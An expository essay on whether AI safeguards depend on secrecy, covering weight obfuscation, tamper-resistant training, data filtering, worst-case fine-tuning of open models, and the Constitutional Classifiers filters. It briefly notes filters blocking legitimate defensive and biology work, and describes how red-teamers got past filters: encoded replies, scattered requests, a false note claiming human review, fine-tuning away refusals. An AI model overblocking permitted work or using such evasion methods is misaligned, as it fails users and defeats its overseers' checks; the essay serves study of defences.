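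Obfuscation aims to let a program run on a customer's machine and reveal nothing except its output, which would solve the studios' problem. A developer could combine a model and a filter in one obfuscated program, which customers could run but not separate into its parts. They would be in much the same position as customers of a hosted service, although nobody could monitor what they asked or ban them.

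In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Boaz Barak and six colleagues defined ideal obfuscation as code from which someone can efficiently learn only what they could also learn by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs. They proved that no method can achieve this for every program.

The core of the proof uses two small programs. Pick two long random numbers, a and b. The first program, C, gives a special answer to one input only:

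C(x) = b if x = a, and 0 otherwise.

The second program, D, takes another program as its input, runs it on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b. Someone who can only send inputs to C will practically never hit on a, so to them C looks like a program that always outputs 0. Someone who has C's code, however scrambled, can give it to D and get a 1, which tells them something about C that they could not have learned by trying inputs. Barak and colleagues then combined C and D into a single program that no method can obfuscate in the ideal sense.

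The theorem rules out a method that can obfuscate every program. It doesn't show that a language model can't be obfuscated, since the programs in the proof are artificial and depend on receiving code as input. Cryptographers can obfuscate some simple programs, such as one that checks a password, if certain plausible assumptions hold.

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody should be able to tell which of the two they have after obfuscation. Sanjam Garg and colleagues published the first candidate method in 2013. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020), by Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai, showed how to build such obfuscation from assumptions that cryptographers had studied for years.

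The weaker guarantee could still be valuable for a model. Suppose a model with a built-in filter answers every possible request exactly as some other program of the same size would, and that the other program never contained the dangerous knowledge. An attacker couldn't tell the obfuscated versions of the two apart, so the obfuscated model would help them no more than the other program would. But one reworded request that gets past the filter breaks the equivalence, and no developer has a filter that never misses. The known constructions are also far too slow for a program with billions of weights.

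### Weights in a protected form

Engineers have also looked for less demanding ways to publish a model without exposing its weights. TaylorMLP, a scheme from 2024, replaces some of the weights with other numbers calculated from them. Customers can run the protected model and get the same answers, but are not supposed to be able to recover the original weights. The protected model runs up to eight times more slowly, a delay intended to deter abuse and to distinguish free users from authorised ones.

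Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, objected that the security of such schemes rested on informal arguments. They defined security by games, as cryptographers do for ciphers, and proposed three:

1. The attacker receives the protected weights and has to recover the originals, or something very close to them.
2. The attacker has to get the model's answers for less computing than the protected version needs.
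3. The attacker receives two models trained on the same data, along with a protected version of one of them, and has to say which one it came from.

TaylorMLP is plainly insecure, because it lost the first game, which is the hardest for an attacker to win. The team attacked six language models with between 125 million and 13 billion weights, and recovered between 99.76 and 100 per cent of the protected weights to within 1 per cent of their true values. Recovering the largest model's weights took less than ten minutes and cost 22 cents.

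The third game may be too demanding for any usable scheme. A protected model has to produce the same outputs as the original, so an attacker who has both candidates can run all three models on the same inputs and see which candidate matches. A scheme could withstand this attack only if the two candidates behaved alike. The definition of indistinguishability obfuscation includes that condition, and a future definition for weights would probably need a similar one.

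None of the three games is directly about misuse. A customer who can't recover a single weight can still ask the model a dangerous question, so a protected release would also need a filter that the customer could not remove.

TaylorMLP uses no key and its method is public, so its only protection is the difficulty of reversing a known calculation. A scheme with a key could do better, but someone has to hold the key. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) discusses two possibilities, one of which is to tie the model to secure hardware that runs only certified models. A good chip may protect its secrets far longer than a DVD player did, but the customer still owns it, and specialised hardware would exclude many people who want open weights.

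The developer could instead publish the model in encrypted form and keep the sole ability to encrypt inputs for it. This does pass the disclosure test, because the developer has a real key. But customers then need the developer's help with every request, which they hoped to avoid by downloading the model. Existing tools can handle encrypted models with at most tens of millions of weights, far fewer than a leading model has. Casper and colleagues don't count either arrangement as an open-weight release, but suggest both as possible intermediate stages before one.

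### Training that resists tampering

Other researchers leave the weights readable but try to train the model before release so that fine-tuning it towards harmful behaviour will be slow or will damage it. The safeguard is the extra work this creates for an attacker, often measured in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly.

According to Casper and colleagues, researchers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other teams test them, the best defences last only several hundred steps. Ciphers have likewise seemed stronger when only their designers had examined them. The defences that last longest also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

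In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason for some of these failures. They treated tamper resistance as controlling how fast fine-tuning progresses, and built a defence, SpecDef, on that basis. SpecDef worked well against ordinary fine-tuning, including on a model with 20 billion weights, and barely changed the model's scores on general tests. The ten earlier defences they compared with it all failed.

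They then proved that an attacker who understands SpecDef can undo it with modest effort, as with a broad class of defences that work by slowing training. Each tenfold increase in the strength of such a defence adds only a fixed amount to the attacker's work, whereas lengthening a cipher's key multiplies it. The defender therefore can't make an attack impractical just by strengthening the defence.

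By the disclosure test, a defence of this kind relies on obscurity, since it stops only people who don't know how it works. It may still be worth having. Rosati and colleagues distinguish attackers from people who damage a safeguard by accident, such as a company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents and finds it more likely to give dangerous help. They concluded that stopping determined attackers requires methods that do something other than slow down training.

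### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this for biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models had the same design but differed in what the team had removed from the training text.

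The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms from a list that another language model had compiled from papers on sensitive biology. More than 90 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. The rest went to a small AI classifier that judged whether a document was about the sensitive subject or merely mentioned it. The classifier used less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8 per cent of the main training text.

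To measure the result, the team used multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological threats, chosen to be harmless in themselves. The standard set was easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on general subjects.

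The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly disabled those defences but had no effect on the filtered models, because the text contained nothing about biology.

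Filtering does better on the disclosure test than a lock, because the model contains no hidden ability for an informed attacker to release. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models but, as a precaution, withheld the documents that the filter had removed. Those documents are the nearest thing they have to a secret, but a weak one, since they came from public sources and someone else could gather similar ones.

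Filtering works better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour. Other teams filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise information to explain a laboratory technique, and that only a small share of documents contains it. A model doesn't need such information to be rude or agree to a harmful request, so it can pick up these tendencies almost anywhere in its training data.

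### How easily an absent ability comes back

O'Brien and colleagues considered their models' resistance "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. Each attempt to retrain one took about 17 hours on two graphics chips. The 305 million tokens were less than a thousandth of the text used for the original training. Anyone able to run a hundred training steps could run several thousand more for little extra money. Adding a missing ability to an existing model therefore costs far less than creating that ability from nothing.

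They thought that good training material might be a bigger obstacle than computing. The harmless dataset and questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would need rarer expertise and might be harder to collect. This could plausibly hinder an amateur, but it would be less of an obstacle for a government laboratory, which may already employ the experts.

How long filtering holds also depends on the test. Rosati and colleagues tested one of the filtered models in a different set-up, and under one set of conditions it reached their target score in just over 100 training steps. An ordinary model reached that score much sooner, so filtering had helped, but by far less than the 10,000-step figure suggests. The two teams used different targets and training conditions, so neither number measures the strength of filtering in general.

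The attacker may not need to retrain the model. When O'Brien and colleagues put the abstract of a relevant paper into the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Filtering had kept the facts out of the models but left them able to use information supplied in the prompt. One of the defences added after training made the models worse at using such passages, and combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the facts.

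A model adds less where information is easy to find, because a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model's help. But experts are much better than beginners at knowing what to search for and how to use what they find. Casper and colleagues expect that the same may be true of models, which would leave a model without the background knowledge at a disadvantage even with a search engine. They knew of no direct test of this on large models.

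### Knowledge in a removable module

Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A developer that wanted to give vaccine researchers a model with advanced virology, and everyone else a model without it, would have to train twice. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to get both models from one training run, in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic.

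One group of researchers added small groups of extra neurons, called modules, to every layer of a model, with one module for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared weights learn from only part of it. Most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module, which the developer can later switch off or delete. In their most realistic experiment, the researchers gave a model of 800 million weights four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Because each module can be on or off, the developer gets 16 versions of the model. Training just five separate models on filtered data for comparison took five times as much computing.

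The team scored each version by asking how far an ordinary model had got through its training when it could predict the same text equally well:

score = (training the ordinary model needed to match this version) / (the ordinary model's full training).

A score of 1 means that nothing is missing. In a first experiment with children's stories sorted by topic, a topic the team kept scored 0.99 and one they removed scored 0.61. A model trained without the removed topic scored 0.65 on it. Scores for an absent topic are this high because predicting a story about a deadline, for example, mostly takes ordinary English. The difference between kept and removed subjects widened as the team went from models with 50 million weights to models with 5 billion. They suspect that more of what a large model learns about a subject is specific to that subject.

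Modules also worked better than filtering when the labels were incomplete. With only half of the training text labelled, the modular model scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and the filtered models scored 0.85. A filtered model learns from any sensitive document that nobody has labelled, whereas much of what the modular model learns from such documents still seems to end up in the right module. No developer can label trillions of words perfectly, so this advantage may matter more in practice than the small differences elsewhere.

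After deleting a module, the team tried to retrain the model on the subject that had been removed, and found it about as resistant to relearning as a model trained on filtered data. But they used only about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues. They said their test represented a limited adversary, and expected that someone with much more text or computing power could partly restore the ability, as with filtered models.

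A deleted module resembles the withheld weights of a closed model, on a smaller scale, because it is valuable content that the developer has to guard. It is like a key in that the developer publishes everything else, and the public copies are bad at virology without it. But if the module leaks, anyone can add it to any copy, and the developer can't change the copies to make it useless. An attacker who has never seen the module can also train a substitute from published papers.

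In the July reply that Anthropic published, Amodei mentioned this research as one of the methods that might make open-weight models safer. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* is more cautious. It calls the results preliminary and says the company has not used the method in any production model and may never use it. The experiments measured how well a model predicted text, which is only a rough guide to what the model can help someone do. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

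The hardest problem, which also affects filtering, is that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to useful ones for any method to separate them. Papers about a rare virus form a fairly distinct group, which makes them easier to filter out. But breaking into computers takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing programs, so a model that has learned to program may need to learn little more to do it.

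### Testing a model as if its safeguards were gone

Since none of these methods is guaranteed to stop a determined attacker, a developer has to ask how much harm its model could do without them. OpenAI tried to answer this before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model until it reached what OpenAI calls High capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity. It also asked whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. High capability in biology means giving beginners meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats.

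Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The team imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, could collect specialised data and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They then acted as this attacker, removing the model's refusals and training it to be as capable as possible in each field. OpenAI has not released the altered versions.

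In biology, the altered model did better than the original, partly because it no longer refused. OpenAI had already judged o3, one of its closed models, to be below High capability. The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the altered model did not reach High capability in either field.

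One result is evidence against mild filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's training text, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut in that way. O'Brien and colleagues had removed every document their list flagged, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results, since a model can still learn a subject from half of the usual text.

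The tests follow the spirit of Kerckhoffs's principle more closely than most safeguards do, because they assume the enemy has the whole system. But they can only establish a minimum for what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data were limited, that their software tools were simple, and that an attacker might gain more by putting back the text OpenAI had filtered out. A cipher's designer can choose a key long enough to allow for decades of faster computers, but nobody knows how much to add to a model's test scores to allow for the tools attackers will have in five years, when copies of the model will still be in circulation.

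The second question has a different weakness, which is that it covers only one release at a time. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so releasing gpt-oss seemed to add little. If every developer reasons this way, open-weight models could reach a dangerous level through a series of small steps, none of which looks important. Wallace and colleagues recognized this problem and advised developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as what it adds.

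OpenAI was right to assume that the refusals would not last. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions without safeguards appeared after the release. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues still knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it in this way before release. Özcan and colleagues also object that OpenAI judged its own model by its own framework, with no outside oversight. They want shared standards that set stricter conditions for more capable models and might limit some weights to verified users.

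## Secrecy in the safeguards around closed models

A company that hosts its own model can add safeguards that customers cannot remove and decide how much to disclose about them. If those safeguards work only while attackers don't understand them, the company is relying on security through obscurity, even if it has good reasons for withholding the weights.

### What developers hide besides weights

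Developers of closed models may hide the design and weights of their filters, the instructions they give a model before each conversation, the score at which a filter blocks a request, their rules for banning customers, known failures, and test results. The result of the disclosure test is not the same for all of these.

| Secret | Would the safeguard still hold if this were public? | How the developer could replace it |
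|---|---|---|
| Filter's general design | Yes, if the design is sound | Slowly, by redesigning and retesting it |
| Filter's own weights | Probably not for long | By retraining, in weeks |
| Instructions to the model | Yes, unless they contain a password | In minutes |
| Blocking threshold | Mostly | In minutes |
| Rules for banning customers | Partly | Quickly |
| An unrepaired flaw | No | By repairing the flaw |
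| Test results | Yes | No need to |

Kerckhoffs's principle is easiest to apply to the instructions a developer gives its model. Anthropic publishes its own and does not try to stop customers from getting its model, Claude, to reveal them. A developer that put a password in such instructions could expose it, but could fix this by storing the password elsewhere.

A filter typically gives each exchange a score and blocks those above a set threshold. A customer who learns the threshold gains little, because they still can't see the scores and the company can change the threshold at once. Seeing the scores would help an attacker much more, because they show whether each rewording came closer to passing. A good cipher gives no such hint when a guessed key is nearly correct. Anyone with a copy of the filter's weights could calculate the scores on their own computer, test thousands of rewordings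 without the company seeing them, and send only the one that passed.

Rules for banning customers become somewhat less effective once they are public. If attackers knew that a company closed accounts after ten blocked requests in a day, they would stop at nine. By Swire's reasoning, secrecy is especially useful here because people under surveillance learn little from each attempt. In a 2025 summary of its safeguards, Anthropic said that it also ran more powerful filters offline to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. An offline check gives customers no immediate response, so they can't easily tell which message it flagged.

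Some rules contain information that would do lasting damage if it got out. Anthropic built a filter for nuclear weapons questions from a government list of warning signs, prepared at a classification level that let officials share it with the company. Publishing the list might tell a would-be weapon builder which topics matter, and no later change to the filter would undo that. Anthropic has published a detailed list of forbidden hacking tasks, but that list doesn't pose the same risk because criminals already know that ransomware is useful to them.

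A known failure should stay secret only until someone has had time to repair it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes how Anthropic's filters for biological weapons were off for 11 months in conversations with contractors, a total of 133 million exchanges. The company disclosed the gap afterwards, and announcing it while it was still open would have invited misuse. Studying a description of the filters would not have revealed the gap, because the filters were not running. The company also downgraded a verdict it had reached in February, which had been too favourable.

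### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic has published a good deal about one safeguard, Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version. Staff write a list of rules, called a constitution, about what the model may discuss. It may give recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model then writes many examples of permitted and forbidden requests and answers. Software translates and rephrases them, and puts some into the style of known jailbreaks. The team trains another language model on these examples to tell the two kinds apart.

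The first version used one filter to check the customer's request and another to check the answer. The answer filter could stop the model partway through a sentence, but it was not given the request, so attackers could have the model reply in a code that made sense only when read with the request. They could also scatter a request through harmless-looking material. Changing a filter's threshold would not have fixed either weakness.

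Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, addressed the problem by judging each answer together with the request. This required more computation, so they added a first stage that needs very little, called a linear probe. The probe scores the numbers that Claude calculates internally as it writes, rather than the text itself. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The team calculated that a probe on one mid-sized model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate model.

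If the probe's score is high enough, a separate filter examines the exchange, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × separate filter's score.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the system blocks any total above zero. An attacker disguises a request so well that the separate filter gives it −3, but the probe gives it 4. The total is (0.55 × 4) − (0.45 × 3) = 0.85, so the system still blocks it. An attacker who can't see either score gains almost nothing from knowing the two multipliers, so Anthropic lost little by publishing them.

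Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a test of the system on a month of real traffic. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the separate filter, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent of all exchanges for refusal. The paper reports that the system needs roughly 1 per cent extra computing, down from 23.7 per cent for the 2025 version.

Anthropic considers the probe harder to fool than an ordinary filter because attackers can't easily control Claude's internal numbers. Attackers who had stolen copies of both the probe and Claude's weights could practise doing so. To that extent, the weights are part of a secret safeguard as well as what the company is guarding.

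### What the tests measured

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early prototype, and about 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. They had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a subject, and use it to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody got such answers to all ten. But the prototype would also have refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product.

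Anthropic then let the public attack a more practical version for a week in February 2025. According to its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. The system held for five days before four participants got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. The attackers had some unusual advantages, since automatic grading showed them when an answer was good enough and the company left the filters unchanged all week.

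Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems by counting serious flaws, meaning attacks that got at least half the usual detail on more than five of eight questions.

| System | Attempts | Serious flaws | Flaws per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter that sees both | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
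| Two stages, without the probe | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The latest system has the lowest rate of flaws, but that rate is based on a single flaw. If the system were as easy to break as the previous one, testers making 198,000 attempts would still find at most one flaw about 48 per cent of the time. At the oldest system's rate, they would do so about 12 per cent of the time. Both figures assume that flaws are found independently and by chance. The tests are therefore good evidence that the new system is far cheaper, but only weak evidence that it is harder to break.

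Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the latest system in about 1,700 hours of testing. Bounty hunters had also failed to find one for its predecessor, but experts outside the programme found one with considerable effort and automated tools. The bounty hunters were competing for at most $35,000, and a government seeking a weapon could spend far more.

### How much the attackers knew

Kerckhoffs's principle calls for testing a system against attackers who know its design, and Anthropic has partly done this. Sharma and colleagues (2025) described the system's architecture to their testers, but left some details of how they built the filters out of their paper "to preserve system security". Cunningham and colleagues largely followed the same procedure. They don't say what they told their testers, who could by then have read the 2025 paper.

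Government testers at AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), knew much more. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave them the architecture, a record of known flaws, the detailed rules on forbidden requests, versions of the model without safeguards, and the filters' live scores. Anthropic found that this let the testers concentrate on promising targets instead of searching blindly.

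These testers found a range of flaws, both before and after release. They got past an early version with a false note saying that a human had already reviewed the material. They also built a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. So the early filters failed against informed attackers, and their security had probably depended partly on ordinary attackers knowing less. Anthropic has not published a comparable measurement for the latest version, such as how many hours fully informed testers need to break it.

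A filter also has no obvious key that the company could keep secret while publishing the rest. The nearest equivalent is the filter's own weights, which do not appear in Anthropic's list of what it gave the testers. The company can replace them by retraining, but the new filter may miss some of the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that two separately trained filters agreed more with each other about which attacks looked suspicious than one of them did with the probe. Someone who had studied a stolen filter might therefore find its replacement easier to attack, whereas knowing an old random key is no help in guessing the new one.

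### Measures that people can game

Hall and colleagues favour openness, but they give the best argument for some secrecy. Developers build many AI systems to score well on a measure that only approximates what they want, and the safeguards they add later use such measures too. People who know the measure can satisfy it without doing what the developer intended. If job applicants learned which phrases an automatic screening program rewarded, they would add them to their applications, and the program would get worse at choosing staff. Hall and colleagues find no good analogue for this in security. AES, for example, encrypts just as well when its design is public.

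Their contrast is fair for ciphers but less fair for security in general. Schneier's list of airport secrets included the criteria for searching passengers, which smugglers could game in the same way. Airports and AI companies both have to judge strangers by outward signs, and neither can replace that judgement with a secret key.

Hall and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument and leave it unresolved. They say that measures are an essential part of how an AI system works, so anyone who analyses the system without them will probably misunderstand it. Sometimes the measure is also what people most need to examine, as when a rejected applicant wants to know whether the screening was fair.

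The 2025 prototype test supports their reply. A language model marked each answer against a list of expected facts, and testers learned only which answers had reached half marks. Some testers gamed the marking by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless, and others by getting very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected facts. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful testers had mainly exploited the marking rather than beaten the filters. Withholding the scores did not prevent this, and readers can interpret the results properly only because the team explained how the marking worked.

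For later tests, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the earlier questions and marking schemes to practise on, which improved the testers' reports. Test questions resemble keys because a team can write new ones and release the old. A developer can't do the same with a filter's rules without retraining the filter each time.

### Publishing flaws in stages

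A developer can publish its designs and failures while withholding its weights. Security researchers already have a procedure for disclosing failures, called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately, then publishes after allowing time for repairs. Hall and colleagues report that the profession generally prefers this to publishing everything immediately, as long as the flaw eventually becomes public.

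AI companies already do some of this. Anthropic described the types of flaws the government testers found but left out the exact wording of the attacks, so other developers could check for similar weaknesses and attackers learned little. But it gave no dates, so readers can't tell how long each flaw stayed open. OpenAI has published an outline of its two-stage biology filter, and Cunningham and colleagues compare that filter with their own.

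Disclosure can harm a developer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains what led to the government order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, attributes the same figure to the company.

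The repair took less than three weeks, which shows how quickly a host can replace a filter. But the company had lost its two best models over a flaw it considered minor, and other developers may prefer that outsiders not look for flaws. To make responses to such flaws more predictable, Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft scale Anthropic published is based on how far a technique takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs, and how easily others could obtain it.

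A technique gets a full score on that last point if it is public or very easy to find, and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. This counts secrecy as protection, which makes sense while engineers are working on a repair. If the silence continues, Bellovin and Bush's objection applies, because somebody else may find the same technique. A company that wants a low rating also has a reason to keep the reporter quiet. A time limit on the lower score would remove much of that incentive.

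Bounty programmes pay people to look for flaws and give them permission to do so. Anthropic paid $95,000 during the prototype test and $55,000 after the public trial, and it now accepts reports about Fable 5 through HackerOne, which runs such programmes. The weakness of these programmes is that the developer decides what they cover and sometimes who may join. Anthropic chose the 405 testers for its prototype from 800 applicants.

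Legal protection would help other researchers. Hall and colleagues note that security researchers still face legal threats over their work, although practices have improved over decades, and that researchers who study AI are at risk because companies' policies are unclear and inconsistent. A developer could promise not to sue or ban anyone who tests its safeguards in good faith and reports the results privately. Some attackers would claim to be testers, so the promise would need conditions, such as reporting promptly and not using the dangerous answers. Hall and colleagues also warn against copying computer security's procedures exactly, since a flaw in an AI system can affect people whom nobody thinks to warn, including those whose data was used to train it.

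### Access for verified defenders

Publishing a filter's rules does not help a defender whose work the filter blocks. The safeguards on commercial models blocked requests from Hugging Face's staff when they were investigating the break-in. Anthropic has published a list that includes log analysis and incident response among the benign uses of Fable 5, so outsiders can at least see that refusing such work would be a mistake rather than policy.

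Some refusals are a matter of policy. When Fable 5 returned in July, it was meant to refuse help with penetration testing, in which an organisation pays people to attack its own systems, until Anthropic had better ways to restrict such help to legitimate users. In October, Anthropic expanded a programme, described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026), that offers qualifying security professionals three levels of access with less blocking. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) also reported the expansion. Lagonsin's *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (2026) adds that Anthropic reviews applications itself and still blocks prohibited uses for everyone it accepts. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) had announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source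 software.

When Fable 5 launched, a filter blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules and retraining it, which cut the number of diverted questions by about 85 per cent. But questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development. Anthropic has since opened a separate verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive safeguards on some of its other models.

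Verification gives the companies new power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that they now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools, and OpenAI runs its own trusted-access programme. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* proposes checking the request as well as the person. A security team could prove that its logs came from its own machines, and the provider could then lift the relevant safeguards for that task alone. OpenMined, a non-profit, is promoting its own technology, and it says only that a provider could consider such an exception. The idea would still suit a small hospital that was under attack and had never applied for special status.

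People who want open weights would get much less from this policy than from a release. They could study the design and report flaws, but they could not run the model, and they would have to trust that the company's servers work as its papers describe. Even an honest company's servers may not. During the 2025 prototype test, a programming error let the model keep generating text for up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged an answer as harmful. The published design was sound on that point, and only people testing the running system could have found the mistake.
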